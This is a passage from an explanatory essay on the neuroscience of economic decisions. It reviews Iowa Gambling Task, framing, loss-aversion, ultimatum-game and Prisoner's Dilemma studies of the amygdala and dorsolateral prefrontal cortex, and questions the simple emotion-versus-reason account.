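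A player receives $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards, and tries to win as much as possible. Every card from decks A and B pays $100, and every card from decks C and D pays $50. Some cards also carry a loss, which the player cannot predict. The game ends after 100 cards, but players do not know this in advance. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the payoffs card by card, and they add up as follows:

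| Deck | Gain per card | Losses in the first ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (bad) | $100 | Five, between $150 and $350 | –$250 |
| B (bad) | $100 | One of $1,250 | –$250 |
| C (good) | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D (good) | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

The expected value of a card is its gain minus the average loss per card. For a bad deck and a good deck, this gives

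$$E(\text{bad}) = 100 - \frac{1250}{10} = -25 \qquad E(\text{good}) = 50 - \frac{250}{10} = +25$$

At these rates, 100 cards from the bad decks would cost $2,500, more than the whole loan, and 100 cards from the good decks would earn $2,500. Avoiding frequent losses does not help a player find the good decks. *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* points out that decks A and C both carry a loss on half their cards, and decks B and D on one card in ten.

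The bad decks also look better at first. Deck B produces no loss until about the ninth card, so a player is $800 ahead after eight cards from it. Healthy players gradually move from the bad decks to the good ones. Patients with vmPFC damage keep returning to the bad decks, even though some of them can say which decks are bad.

### Somatic markers

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed the somatic marker hypothesis to explain patients like these, whose intelligence was largely intact but whose emotional reactions were impaired. According to the hypothesis, people learn to associate bodily reactions with the outcomes of their actions. When they later consider a similar action, the reaction returns, either in the body or as a simulation in the brain, and works as a warning or an encouragement. They may experience it as a gut feeling or not notice it.

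Bechara's team looked for these markers by measuring skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating and so indicates bodily arousal. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) describes the main result, which they had published in 1997. Healthy players developed a skin response in the five seconds before they chose a risky card. These responses and a preference for the good decks both began before the players reported a hunch about the decks, which happened at around the 50th card on average. They could explain the game at around the 80th. The vmPFC patients never developed these anticipatory responses.

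If emotional reactions guide the choices, damage to the amygdala should disrupt those choices too. In *Different contributions of the human amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex to decision-making*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1999) tested people with bilateral damage to either the amygdala or the vmPFC, but not both. They also tried fear conditioning, using images and an unpleasantly loud sound.

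| | Amygdala damage | vmPFC damage |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in the gambling task | Poor | Poor |
| Skin response before a risky choice | Absent | Absent |
| Skin response after winning or losing | Absent | Present |
| Learned skin response to the images | Absent | Present |

The two groups made equally poor choices, but probably for different reasons. The amygdala patients had no bodily reaction to winning or losing, so they had no reaction to associate with a deck. The vmPFC patients did react to each outcome, but the reaction did not return when they considered the same deck again. On this reading, the amygdala produces the first emotional response to an outcome, and the vmPFC brings it back when a person predicts that outcome.

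This result fits poorly with a simple split between an impulsive amygdala and a rational prefrontal cortex. If the amygdala supplied the temptation of the $100 cards, losing it should have made the bad decks less attractive. A two-system theorist could answer that the amygdala signals immediate pain as well as immediate pleasure, so the patients lost the warnings along with the temptations. That answer is reasonable, but it implies that good decisions need information from the amygdala. Even *The amygdala and decision-making*, which calls the amygdala "impulsive", reports that patients without it decide badly in the laboratory and in daily life.

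Bechara and colleagues acknowledge that in some other tasks, vmPFC patients make better decisions than healthy people because they lack the usual emotional reactions. Whether emotion improves a choice therefore depends on the gamble, and a theory that simply opposes emotion to reason does not predict this.

### The dlPFC in the same game

*Dissociation Of Working Memory from Decision Making within the Human Prefrontal Cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1998) had already tested whether the card game depends on the dlPFC. The study compared 21 healthy people, nine patients with vmPFC damage, and ten patients with damage to the dlPFC or the upper inner part of the frontal lobe. Everyone played the game and did delay tasks, which test working memory.

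The four vmPFC patients whose damage was further forward gambled badly but had normal working memory. The five whose damage was further back did badly at both. Patients with dorsolateral damage on the right had poor working memory but gambled normally, and those with damage on the left did well at both. So it seemed that a person could lose either ability and keep the other. The dorsolateral cortex, the region most closely tied to deliberation, also seemed not to be needed for the gambling game, even though players have plenty of time to think.

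Later studies found that patients with damage restricted to the dlPFC do gamble badly. Bechara and colleagues accepted this in 2005 and attributed it to the patients' problems with working memory and other cognitive abilities. The groups in the 1998 study were so small that a moderate impairment could easily have gone unnoticed. It now appears that damage to any one of the amygdala, the vmPFC and the dlPFC can impair performance. This overlap is expected if the decisions depend on an integrated process, although the different skin responses suggest that the amygdala and the vmPFC contribute to it differently.

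### What the players know

The most disputed claim about the game is that healthy people make good choices before they know why. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the 1997 experiment had missed much of what the players knew. The experimenters had asked players to tell them everything they knew about the game and how they felt about it, and people often leave out tentative ideas when they answer such open questions.

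Maia and McClelland gave 20 students a much more detailed questionnaire after the first 20 cards and then after every ten. The students rated each deck and named the one they would pick if they could use only one for the rest of the game. They also estimated each deck's average result, how often it lost and how large the losses were. Another 20 students answered the original questions, and their results matched those of the 1997 experiment.

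Maia and McClelland also redefined a good choice as one from either of the two decks with the best average results for that player so far. The bad decks start well, so a player who prefers them early on may be responding sensibly to experience.

Each time the researchers asked, most students could identify a good deck, and they tended to identify good decks more reliably than they chose them. Nearly all the students who chose well gave estimates that would justify the choice. One exception was a student who had mostly chosen at random. Another gave the wrong numbers but explained in words why her choice made sense.

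These answers do not prove that conscious knowledge caused the good choices. Maia and McClelland point out that the same knowledge could produce both the choices and the answers, or separate processes could produce them. But if players already know enough to choose well, the game gives no particular reason to believe that an unconscious signal is guiding them.

Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis was about emotional signals, whether conscious or not. They pointed to the vmPFC patients who knew which decks were bad, had no skin response before choosing them and chose them anyway. This is a good argument that knowledge alone is not enough, but what these patients lacked need not be a bodily signal. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found that vmPFC patients had trouble changing their behaviour when a rewarding option became a bad one. When they reordered the cards so that the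 bad decks no longer started well, the patients' overall performance was indistinguishable from healthy people's.

Bechara and colleagues argue that changing course requires an emotional "stop" signal, which they consider a somatic marker. They may be right, but this makes the hypothesis hard to test, because any failure to change course could count as evidence of a missing marker.

The skin responses are also open to dispute. In the original game, the bad decks also have the most variable results, so players might sweat because they are uncertain. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment by Tomb and colleagues in which the good decks had the most variable results. Players had stronger skin responses before choosing the good decks, but still chose them more often. Bechara and the Damasios suggested that these responses were positive markers. But skin conductance alone cannot distinguish a positive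 marker from a negative one, so it cannot show how the signal would guide a player's choice.

Fernie and Tunney later measured skin conductance and asked players every ten cards what they knew about the decks (*Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, 2013). The players did well, but their skin responses before a choice did not differ between decks at any stage. Most had some knowledge of the decks from around the 20th card. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* describes these results and reports several tests of its own, in a game with changing odds, that also found no support for somatic markers.

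The evidence that bodily signals guide healthy players is therefore weak. There is independent evidence that amygdala damage leads to poor choices, but the damage may impair learning from wins and losses more than choosing itself. To separate learning from choosing, researchers need gambles in which players have nothing to learn.

### The framing effect

People often change their choice when the same options are described differently. Two-system theorists have often treated this framing effect as emotion overriding reason. In 2006, Benedetto De Martino and colleagues at University College London scanned 20 people with fMRI to look for its source in the brain.

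A typical trial began with a message that the participant had received £50. The participant then chose between keeping part of it for certain and gambling with the whole amount. The sure option was worded as "keep £20" in the gain version and "lose £30" in the loss version, both of which left the participant with £20. In both versions, a pie chart showed the gamble as a 40 per cent chance of keeping the whole £50 and a 60 per cent chance of losing it all. The gamble's expected value was 0.4 × £50 = £20, the same as the sure amount. Participants did not find out the results during the experiment, so they could not learn from them.

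The participants gambled on 42.9 per cent of the trials in the gain version and 61.6 per cent in the loss version. When the researchers asked afterwards, 16 of the 20 seemed unaware that the wording had affected them.

The amygdala was more active when people went along with the wording, by taking the sure gain or gambling to avoid the sure loss. The anterior cingulate cortex was more active when they went against it. The dlPFC also appeared more active when they went against it, but only at a more lenient statistical threshold. De Martino and colleagues interpreted these results as a conflict between an emotional system based on the amygdala and a more analytic one.

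Amygdala activity did not predict which participants were most susceptible to the wording. Greater resistance to it was correlated with more activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex (0.8) and the vmPFC (0.75). Such high correlations in 20 people are probably inflated, because the researchers searched the brain for the places where the relationship was strongest. Both regions are closely connected with the amygdala, and De Martino and colleagues suggested that they combine emotional and analytic information, which would be closer to an integrated process than to one system suppressing another.

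If the amygdala causes the framing effect, people without an amygdala should not show it. In *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010) gave nearly the same task to two 34-year-old German twins with Urbach-Wiethe disease, which had damaged the whole amygdala on both sides. One twin gambled 15 percentage points more often in the loss version than in the gain version, and the other gambled 18 points more often. Both differences were well within the normal range, and the average among 20 healthy women was 23 points.

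The twins also tended to gamble more than the healthy women in both versions, and Talmi and colleagues estimated that more than 90 per cent of healthy people would gamble less than they did. With only two patients, this difference did not quite reach statistical significance (p between 0.06 and 0.08). The twins did understand the task, since they did as well as the healthy women on trials where one option was clearly better, such as a 95 per cent chance of keeping everything against a sure half.

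Talmi and colleagues offer two explanations for the intact framing effect. The amygdala may become active during these choices without causing them, perhaps because it signals that an option fits the wording. Alternatively, the disease may have damaged the amygdala early enough in life for other regions to take over its role. Evidence from two patients is not enough to decide between these explanations, but it shows that a brain can produce a normal framing effect without a working amygdala.

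The healthy women's response times did not fit the two-system explanation very well either. If people go along with the wording by default and need deliberation to resist it, they should take longer to choose against it. The women took longer to choose the gamble than the sure amount, but they did not take significantly longer to choose against the wording than with it. The sample of 20 could have been too small to detect a small difference.

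In *Reason's Enemy Is Not Emotion*, Li, Smith and colleagues (2017) tested another explanation, that people follow the wording when they are not thinking very hard. They scanned 143 people during 126 choices similar to those in the 2006 experiment. They then compared the pattern of activity across the whole brain with maps from a database of more than 8,000 imaging studies. Each map shows where activity is associated with one of 2,592 terms, such as "emotion" or "resting".

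When people went along with the wording, the amygdala was again more active. But the overall pattern of brain activity looked most like that of a resting brain, and when people went against the wording, it looked most like that of a brain working on a task. In individual choices, people were more likely to go along with the wording if their activity resembled the resting pattern, but resemblance to the emotional patterns did not predict the choice.

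This method is still reverse inference, but using the whole brain makes it more reliable than using one region. The researchers had to leave out people who almost always or almost never gambled, because those people provided no choices to compare. Their sample was still about seven times as large as that of the 2006 experiment. They found the same amygdala activity, but also good reason to doubt that emotion explained it.

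Li and colleagues' explanation keeps part of the two-system account. People may accept the suggested option when they make little effort and resist it when they make more. But the researchers describe a continuum of engagement, which does not require two separate systems and whose low-effort end is not specifically emotional. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* concludes that brain research has not yet shown which processes cause the effect. In some of the work it reviews, the amygdala has no direct role, and the right middle frontal gyrus, which includes much of the dlPFC, is sensitive to the wording.

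### Loss aversion without an amygdala

Many people refuse a coin toss that would win them £12 or lose them £10, even though it is worth £1 on average. Economists call this loss aversion, because a loss seems to count for more than a gain of the same size. A simple formula for the value of a coin toss is

$$V = 0.5 \times \text{gain} - 0.5 \times \lambda \times \text{loss}$$

where λ is the extra weight on losses. Someone with λ = 1 values this bet at 6 – 5 = +1 and accepts it. Someone with λ = 2 values it at 6 – 10 = –4 and refuses.

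In 2010, De Martino, Colin Camerer and Ralph Adolphs reported that two patients with amygdala damage on both sides did not show the usual loss aversion. This result fits the simple split best of all the results on gambling. The patients came closer than healthy people to judging a bet by its average payoff, which many economists would call more rational. The result also fits the idea that the amygdala curbs risky actions, and is consistent with Talmi's twins gambling more.

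It is harder to reconcile with the twins' normal framing effect. A common explanation of framing is that the word "lose" makes the sure option unattractive because people dislike losses. If the amygdala is necessary for that dislike, the wording should have had little effect on the twins. Perhaps framing has another cause, such as low effort, or the twins' brains had compensated for damage in a way the other patients' brains had not.

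An earlier lesion study, *Neural Correlates of Adaptive Decision Making for Risky Gains and Losses*, found that people with amygdala damage made worse decisions about possible gains but not about possible losses. Talmi and colleagues note that these patients had extensive damage to the temporal lobe, so amygdala damage may not explain all of their difficulties. The gambles also differed, since this study presented gains and losses separately, while a coin toss combines both in one bet. These studies agree that amygdala damage can make people take more risks, but they differ on whether it does so by weakening the fear of loss.

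### Where the options compete

Recordings from inside the brain show that, as a choice between gambles develops, the amygdala carries a much more refined signal than the two-system hypothesis predicts. Under that hypothesis, the amygdala should signal only a crude preference, while the dlPFC should favour the option with the better expected outcome.

Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, recorded from single amygdala neurons in two macaques working for juice. They used the continuity axiom from economic theory to test whether the neurons combine the probability and size of a reward into a single value. Under this axiom, if an animal with a consistent scale of value prefers option A to B and B to C, there must be some probability at which it finds a gamble between A and C exactly as attractive as B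 for certain.

For example, let A be 0.6 ml of juice, B 0.4 ml and C 0.05 ml. A monkey that cared only about the average amount would be indifferent when

$$0.6p + 0.05(1 - p) = 0.4$$

which gives p ≈ 0.64. A monkey that enjoyed risk would be indifferent at a lower probability, and a cautious one at a higher probability. The indifference point therefore reveals the animal's own valuation, which may differ from the average amount of juice.

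Both monkeys' choices fitted the axiom. The researchers also recorded from the amygdala while the monkeys simply watched one picture showing the probability of juice and then another showing the amount. Neurons gave graded responses to both probability and amount, and responded equally to options that the monkey valued equally. When the monkeys had to choose, amygdala neurons combined probability and amount directly, and also signalled the value of the chosen option and the choice itself.

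The deliberative system is supposed to compare expected outcomes, but here amygdala neurons carry the values needed for this comparison. The pictures appeared one after the other, so the monkeys also had to remember the first until they saw the second. However, the monkeys had trained for 18 to 24 months, and recordings like these cannot show that the choice depends on the neurons.

The amygdala may help make the decision. *Functions of primate amygdala neurons in economic decisions and social decision simulation* describes individual neurons that first signal the value of an option and then signal the animal's choice. Other neurons reflect a comparison of two options or the difficulty of choosing between them. If these neurons contribute to the choice, at least some of the competition between options takes place in the amygdala.

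Evidence also suggests that the amygdala shapes value signals in other brain regions. *Contributions of the Amygdala to Reward Expectancy and Choice Signals* reports fMRI scans of two people with damage confined to the amygdala on both sides. They had to learn which of two choices paid better, and to switch when the odds changed. According to Talmi and colleagues, the patients' ventral prefrontal cortex responded normally to wins and losses, but unlike in healthy people, its response did not reflect how much reward they expected. The prefrontal cortex may therefore need the amygdala to form a normal expectation of reward.

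Two studies from late 2026 recorded brain activity from electrodes inside people's skulls. In *High-frequency broadband activity in a distributed set of regions encodes subjective value* (December 2026), Zeng, Meng and colleagues measured fast electrical activity while people made risky choices. They separated how much a person valued an option from how hard the decision was. The lateral prefrontal cortex, the anterior insula and the middle temporal gyrus carried signals for both. The value signal lasted longer in the lateral prefrontal cortex, and the difficulty signal was stronger in the other two regions. Within each region, the two signals came mostly from different recording sites.

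This evidence suggests that the lateral prefrontal cortex represents how much a person wants an option, rather than only restraining desire. The signals are spread across several regions, so the competition between options may be too. The region that Zeng and colleagues call lateral prefrontal is larger than the dlPFC, and the results do not show whether either signal affects the decision.

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Berkeley looked for the competition in the orbitofrontal cortex. Nautilus' *How Your Brain See-Saws between Risk and Reward* (2026) describes their video game, in which players walk through a maze collecting rubies from treasure chests. At each hallway, players see how many chests and lit bombs it contains and decide whether to enter. Not every bomb explodes, but players lose a point for each one that does. Six patients who already had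 electrodes in the orbitofrontal cortex because of epilepsy or a psychiatric disorder played the game while the researchers recorded activity there.

The researchers found two patches of the orbitofrontal cortex with opposite signals, one associated with going down the hallway and the other with avoiding it. UCSF's *Brain Activity Can Predict a Risky Decision Before It's Made* (2026) describes the two patches as neighbours. When a hallway held only treasure, the "go" signal quickly became dominant. When treasure and bombs were evenly matched, dominance shifted back and forth between the signals before settling on one. The researchers could use this activity to predict a player's choice about half a second in advance, with better than chance accuracy.

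The game produces something like the conflict that two-system theorists describe, with one signal for the reward and another for the danger. But both signals come from the same region, and neither the amygdala nor the dlPFC is needed to explain the electrode recordings. The amygdala could still influence the conflict through its dense connections with the orbitofrontal cortex.

If one of the opposed signals always falls as the other rises, both could reflect a single running estimate of whether the hallway is worth entering. Researchers could test this by stimulating one patch during a difficult choice. If the patches compete, strengthening the "avoid" signal should weaken the "go" signal and make the player more likely to turn away.

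## Rejecting an unfair offer

Many people turn down free money if they think the offer is unfair. In the best-known test of whether the dlPFC restrains these refusals, weakening the region made them less common. The simplest two-system account predicts the opposite, because it treats refusal as an emotional impulse that the dlPFC restrains. A sedative that reduced the amygdala's response to unfair offers also made refusals less common. Unless one of these results is wrong, refusing an unfair offer seems to depend on both regions.

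### The ultimatum game

The economist Werner Güth and his colleagues introduced the ultimatum game in 1982. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the suggestion. If the proposer offers $2 out of $10 and the responder accepts, the responder gets $2 and the proposer keeps $8. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. The two players usually meet only once, so the responder cannot gain by earning a reputation as a tough bargainer.

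A responder who cares only about money will accept $2, because the alternative is nothing, and will accept $1 or a single cent for the same reason. A selfish proposer who expects this will offer as little as possible. In practice, proposers most often offer about half, and responders reject offers of around 20 per cent about half the time. *Diminishing Reciprocal Fairness by Disrupting the Right Prefrontal Cortex* (Knoch, Pascual-Leone and colleagues, 2006) notes that many people reject low offers even when the stakes are as high as three months' income. But responders reject far fewer offers when they believe they are playing against a computer, according to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*.

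Refusing money can also be a calculated choice. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike having less than others. In a simple version of their theory, the value of accepting a low offer is

$$V = \text{own share} - \alpha \times (\text{other's share} - \text{own share})$$

where α is how much the person minds being behind. Accepting $2 out of $10 is worth 2 – 6α, and rejecting it is worth 0. Someone with α = 0.5 values the $2 offer at –1 and rejects it, but values a $4 offer at 4 – 1 = +3 and accepts it. This person compares outcomes exactly as a deliberative process should, and still refuses money. The refusal alone therefore does not reveal which kind of process produced it.

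### Emotion against calculation

Sanfey and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, used fMRI to look for a conflict between emotion and calculation in 19 responders. Each responder met ten people before the scan and then saw one offer, supposedly from each of them, to split $10. The researchers had set these offers in advance: five of $5, one of $3, two of $2 and two of $1. The responders also received the same ten offers from a computer, and in ten control rounds they only pressed a button for money.

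The responders accepted every $5 offer and the vast majority of the $3 offers. They rejected $2 and $1 offers significantly more often when the offers came from a person than from a computer.

Unfair offers from people produced more activity than fair ones in the dlPFC, the anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula. The insula is a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, and its front part often responds to pain, disgust and other unpleasant states. The anterior insula responded more strongly to an offer of $1 than to one of $2. People with a stronger response in the right insula tended to reject more unfair offers (correlation 0.45). Sanfey and colleagues suggested that the insula represents the emotional goal of resisting unfairness, and that the dlPFC represents the cognitive goal of earning money.

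The evidence for the dlPFC's part in this was thin. Its activity was unrelated to how many unfair offers a person accepted (r = 0.04). A relationship appeared only when the researchers compared it with the insula, which was more active than the dlPFC before people rejected an offer and less active before they accepted one. Sanfey and colleagues advised caution about comparing the strength of fMRI signals in different regions. The dlPFC might also have been active because it was helping people hold out for a fair share.

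### Disrupting the dlPFC

Knoch and colleagues realised that the scans fit two opposite explanations. The dlPFC might restrain either an angry impulse to reject the offer or the temptation to take the money. Disrupting it should lead to more rejections in the first case and fewer in the second.

They tested this with magnetic stimulation in 52 people. For 15 minutes, 19 people received slow pulses to the right dlPFC, 17 received them to the left, and 16 had a sham treatment. Slow pulses reduce activity in the cortex beneath the coil, and the effect outlasts the stimulation by about half its duration. Each person then responded to 20 offers for dividing 20 Swiss francs, each involving a different anonymous partner. The only possible offers were 10, 8, 6 or 4 francs. In half the games the partner chose the offer, and in the other half a computer generated it at random, so the partner was not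 to blame.

When a partner chose to offer 4 francs, people accepted 9.3 per cent of the time after the sham treatment, 14.7 per cent after stimulation on the left and 44.7 per cent after stimulation on the right. Yet all three groups rated this offer as very unfair. People in the sham and left groups took much longer to accept 4 francs than 10, while those in the right group accepted both almost equally quickly.

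Knoch and colleagues concluded that the right dlPFC helps people act on their sense of fairness by weakening the pull of self-interest. When a computer generated the offers, people accepted 67.3 per cent of the 4-franc offers on average, with no significant difference between the groups. This supports a more specific version of the conclusion, since stimulation seems to have mattered mainly when a refusal would punish someone for being unfair.

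A few people account for most of the effect. Seven of the 19 people in the right group (37 per cent) accepted every unfair offer, which nobody in the other groups did. This implies that the remaining 12 accepted only about 12 per cent of the 4-franc offers, much like the people in the other groups. Stimulation may affect some people strongly and others hardly at all. But in groups this small, a few people who would have accepted anyway could also produce much of the difference. The difference between the right and left groups was only just significant (p = 0.049).

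### A sedative and the amygdala

Gospic, Mohlin and colleagues (2011), in *Limbic Justice*, suspected that earlier scans had missed a brief response in the amygdala. In Sanfey's experiment, each offer stayed on the screen for six seconds, and the researchers could not tell exactly when a responder recognised it as unfair. Gospic and colleagues therefore filmed people making offers aloud. The speakers named their own share last, so the listener could not judge the offer until the final words.

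In the experiment, 35 participants each watched 45 clips of different people. A third of the clips offered an equal split, a third offered the participant 20 per cent, and a third contained no offer. At the end, the researchers picked three clips at random and paid out real money according to the participant's answers. About an hour before the scan, 18 participants had taken oxazepam, a benzodiazepine sedative, and 17 had taken a placebo.

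Nobody rejected an equal split. The placebo group rejected 37.6 per cent of the unfair offers and the oxazepam group 19.0 per cent, although both groups rated these offers as similarly unfair. In the placebo group, the amygdala responded more strongly to unfair offers than to fair ones, and oxazepam removed this increase. Six people in the placebo group accepted some unfair offers and rejected others in both scanning sessions, and their right amygdala responded more strongly to the offers they rejected. Gospic and colleagues concluded that the amygdala drives an immediate refusal, which they compared to reactive aggression.

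The drug's effects cannot establish that the amygdala was responsible. Oxazepam strengthens the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, and although the amygdala has many GABA receptors, neurons throughout the brain have them too. In the scans, the drug also reduced the response to unfairness in the medial prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. Gospic and colleagues think this happened because these regions received less input from the amygdala, but acknowledge that the drug could have acted there directly. Their main analysis found no significant change in the dlPFC or insula, but a more targeted search afterwards found effects in both.

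In the left amygdala, the average response to fair offers was higher with oxazepam (2.91) than with the placebo (1.50), on the same scale of signal strength, so the drug did not simply quieten the amygdala. It may have changed how people reacted to any request for a decision, or made them less inclined to object. General sedation is not a sufficient explanation, because *Functions of the right DLPFC and right TPJ in proposers and responders* (Speitel, Traut-Mattausch and Jonas, 2019) describes an experiment in which drunk people were more likely than sober people to reject unfair offers.

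The effect on behaviour is also uncertain. The difference in rejections was barely significant (p = 0.0475), and it fell just short of significance after adjusting for the different numbers of men and women in the two groups (p = 0.0675). The study was single-blind, so only the participants were unaware of who had taken the drug. Participants also had to wait between one and five seconds after each clip before they could answer, although the title refers to "immediate" rejection. The amygdala responded early, but a slower process had time to influence the answer.

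### Why would both reduce refusals?

In both experiments, the unfair offer in the main comparison was 20 per cent of the money:

| | Stimulation of the right dlPFC (Knoch and colleagues) | Oxazepam (Gospic and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections with sham or placebo | 90.7% | 37.6% |
| Rejections with treatment | 55.3% | 19.0% |
| Judgement of unfairness | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Prediction of the simple two-system account | More rejections | Fewer rejections |

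The rejection rates without treatment are so different that it makes little sense to compare the sizes of the two effects. Their direction is puzzling, because if refusal is an emotional choice that the dlPFC restrains, the oxazepam result makes sense but the stimulation result is the opposite of what we would expect.

One solution is that the amygdala supplies the urge to punish the proposer, and the dlPFC sustains that urge against the temptation to take the money. Interfering with either region would then reduce refusals, even in people who still thought the offer was unfair. This fits both experiments, but it means that the dlPFC supports one impulse against another, rather than reason against impulse. Christian and Soutschek (2022), in *Causal role of right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex for norm-guided social decision making*, argue that explanations based on restraint leave unclear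 why the dlPFC should restrain the temptation to be selfish rather than the emotional reaction to unfairness.

Gospic and colleagues propose instead that the amygdala produces fast refusals, while the insula might contribute more to slow ones. The dlPFC could also produce a refusal, but a fast one would not need it. They point out that preschool children reject unfair offers before they can explain what is unfair about them.

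If this is right, oxazepam should mainly prevent quick refusals, and disrupting the dlPFC should mainly prevent slow ones. Neither experiment tested this. Gospic's participants had to wait before answering, and Knoch and colleagues reported response times only for accepted offers.

An earlier experiment with magnetic stimulation compared how quickly seven people accepted and rejected unfair offers. *“An Eye for an Eye”?* reports that people who had received a sham treatment rejected unfair offers faster than they accepted them, and that disrupting the right dlPFC reversed this. The paper interprets refusal as the default reaction, which the dlPFC controls. But if the dlPFC restrained refusals, disrupting it should have made them more common. Instead, the seven people tended to accept more unfair offers. In any case, a quick answer is weak evidence of an automatic process.

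A more flexible explanation is that the dlPFC has no preference for money or fairness and helps people pursue whichever goal they hold. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* compared the ultimatum game with a game in which only the responder loses money by refusing. The anterior insula was more active when people rejected unfair offers in both games. The dlPFC was more active for rejections than for acceptances only in the ultimatum game, where a refusal punishes the proposer. This suggests that the dlPFC's activity depends on what a refusal is meant to achieve.

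The right dlPFC can also be active when people choose not to retaliate. *“An Eye for an Eye”?* found this in people who divided money fairly with someone who had treated them unfairly. Tanaka, Shou and colleagues (2022), in *Right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex regulates default prosociality preference*, suggest that people have different starting preferences. Perhaps the region helps generous people hold back and selfish people share, which could explain why it appears to support generosity in some studies and selfishness in others.

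### Later stimulation studies

The results of Ruff, Ugazio and Fehr (2013), in *Changing social norm compliance with noninvasive brain stimulation*, are hard to reconcile with the dlPFC having a fixed goal. They applied a weak electric current through the scalp to the right lateral prefrontal cortex, which includes the right dlPFC. Participants decided how much money to share with another person, who in some rounds could punish them for sharing too little. Making the region more excitable led people to share more under the threat of punishment, but less when sharing was voluntary. Making it less excitable had the opposite effects.

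The results fit neither a region that always promotes fairness nor one that always promotes self-interest. If it always promoted fairness, exciting it should have increased voluntary sharing too, but sharing increased only when people could lose money for sharing too little. Self-interest would explain that result, but then disrupting the region in Knoch's experiment should have made people less willing to take the 4 francs, and it made them more willing.

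The flexible explanation fits both experiments because it allows the goal to vary. It makes a clear prediction only if researchers identify each person's goal before stimulating the brain. Otherwise, they can explain any result by choosing a suitable goal afterwards. Christian Ruff gave BrainFacts a broad interpretation of this kind in *Neural Circuits of Fair Play Discovered in the Human Brain*, suggesting that the region coordinates a whole network to make behaviour comply with social norms.

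Speitel and colleagues obtained a result like Knoch's with electrical stimulation. They analysed data from 64 people, who each made ten offers and then responded to ten. Those who received a current meant to reduce activity in the right dlPFC accepted an average of 5.74 of the ten offers, compared with 4.15 in the sham group, though they judged the offers' fairness in the same way as the other participants. A current meant to increase activity had no significant effect.

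The stimulation did not change how much people offered as proposers. Speitel and colleagues infer that the right dlPFC restrains self-interest when a reward is directly available, rather than applying fairness norms in general. However, even a selfish proposer has a reason to make a fair offer, because the responder might reject a low one. The offers therefore do not distinguish well between fairness and self-interest as motives.

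Some experiments found effects in the opposite direction. *Causal Role of the Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex in Organizational Fairness Perception* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) reports that people rejected more offers in a modified ultimatum game when given the type of current that usually reduces brain activity. In *Empathy Moderates the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* (Brüne, Scheele and colleagues, 2012), researchers asked 20 people how much they would pay to punish someone who had divided money unfairly with a third person. They paid an average of 1.30 units after disruption of the right dlPFC and 1.14 after a sham treatment. The difference was significant only when the researchers accounted for participants' empathy scores.

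Christian and Soutschek combined ten papers on magnetic stimulation, with 358 participants. Across all the games, disrupting the right dlPFC increased selfishness by an average of 0.37 standard deviations, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a decrease of 0.08 to an increase of 0.83, so there may have been no effect. When people were responding to someone else's behaviour or to the threat of punishment, the increase was 0.86 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.43 to 1.29. When they shared money without such a threat, the effect was close to zero and very uncertain.

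This analysis supports Knoch's finding and suggests that it applies to other reactions to unfairness. Christian and Soutschek prefer the explanation that the dlPFC brings into the decision information about the social situation, such as who is to blame. They found no sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished, but such a bias would be hard to detect with only 11 effects in the analysis.

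A larger meta-analysis of 81 effects from 37 magnetic and electrical stimulation studies, *Is the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex causally implicated in prosocial behaviour?*, did find strong evidence of publication bias. Before correcting for this bias, reducing activity in the right dlPFC made people more selfish and increasing it made them less so. The effects were strongest when people returned kindness or punished unfairness, which includes rejecting a low offer. After the correction, the evidence favoured no effect by about four to one, and the estimate for returning kindness and punishing unfairness was also indistinguishable from zero.

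The correction casts doubt on an effect as large as the one Knoch found, but it does not prove that the result was a false positive, because it depends on assumptions about which results went unpublished. If the true effect is close to zero, most of the puzzle disappears, leaving only the uncertain oxazepam result to explain. The idea that the dlPFC restrains refusals would still lack support. It predicts that disrupting the region makes refusals more common, but the uncorrected evidence suggests that disruption makes them less common, and the corrected evidence shows no clear effect in either direction.

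## Cooperating and sharing money

In *Representation of economic preferences in the structure and function of the amygdala*, Fermin, Sakagami and colleagues (2016) argued that some people cooperate automatically, guided by the amygdala, while the dlPFC serves deliberate self-interest. This is almost the opposite of what a two-system account might lead one to expect. Generosity, like refusing an unfair offer, costs money, so it might seem to require the dlPFC to restrain a selfish impulse. The study is one of the more direct tests of the two-system hypothesis because it measured both regions in the same people during the same decisions.

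### The Prisoner's Dilemma in a scanner

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate. They earn more if both cooperate than if neither does, but each is tempted to let the other cooperate alone. In the version that Fermin and colleagues used, both players had a stake of 100, 200 or 400 yen. A player could keep the stake or give it to the other player, and the researchers doubled any money that a player gave. With a stake of ¥100, the players earned:

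| | Partner gives | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Participant gives | ¥200 each | Participant ¥0, partner ¥300 |
| Participant keeps | Participant ¥300, partner ¥0 | ¥100 each |

In this sequential game, the participant in the scanner chose first and the partner saw that choice before responding. Even someone who cares only about money may therefore give, in the hope that the partner will return the favour.

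Participants believed that they were playing against people in another room, but a computer made the partners' choices. It gave 60 per cent of the time if the participant had given, and 10 per cent of the time if the participant had kept the money. For a stake of ¥100, the average earnings in yen were therefore

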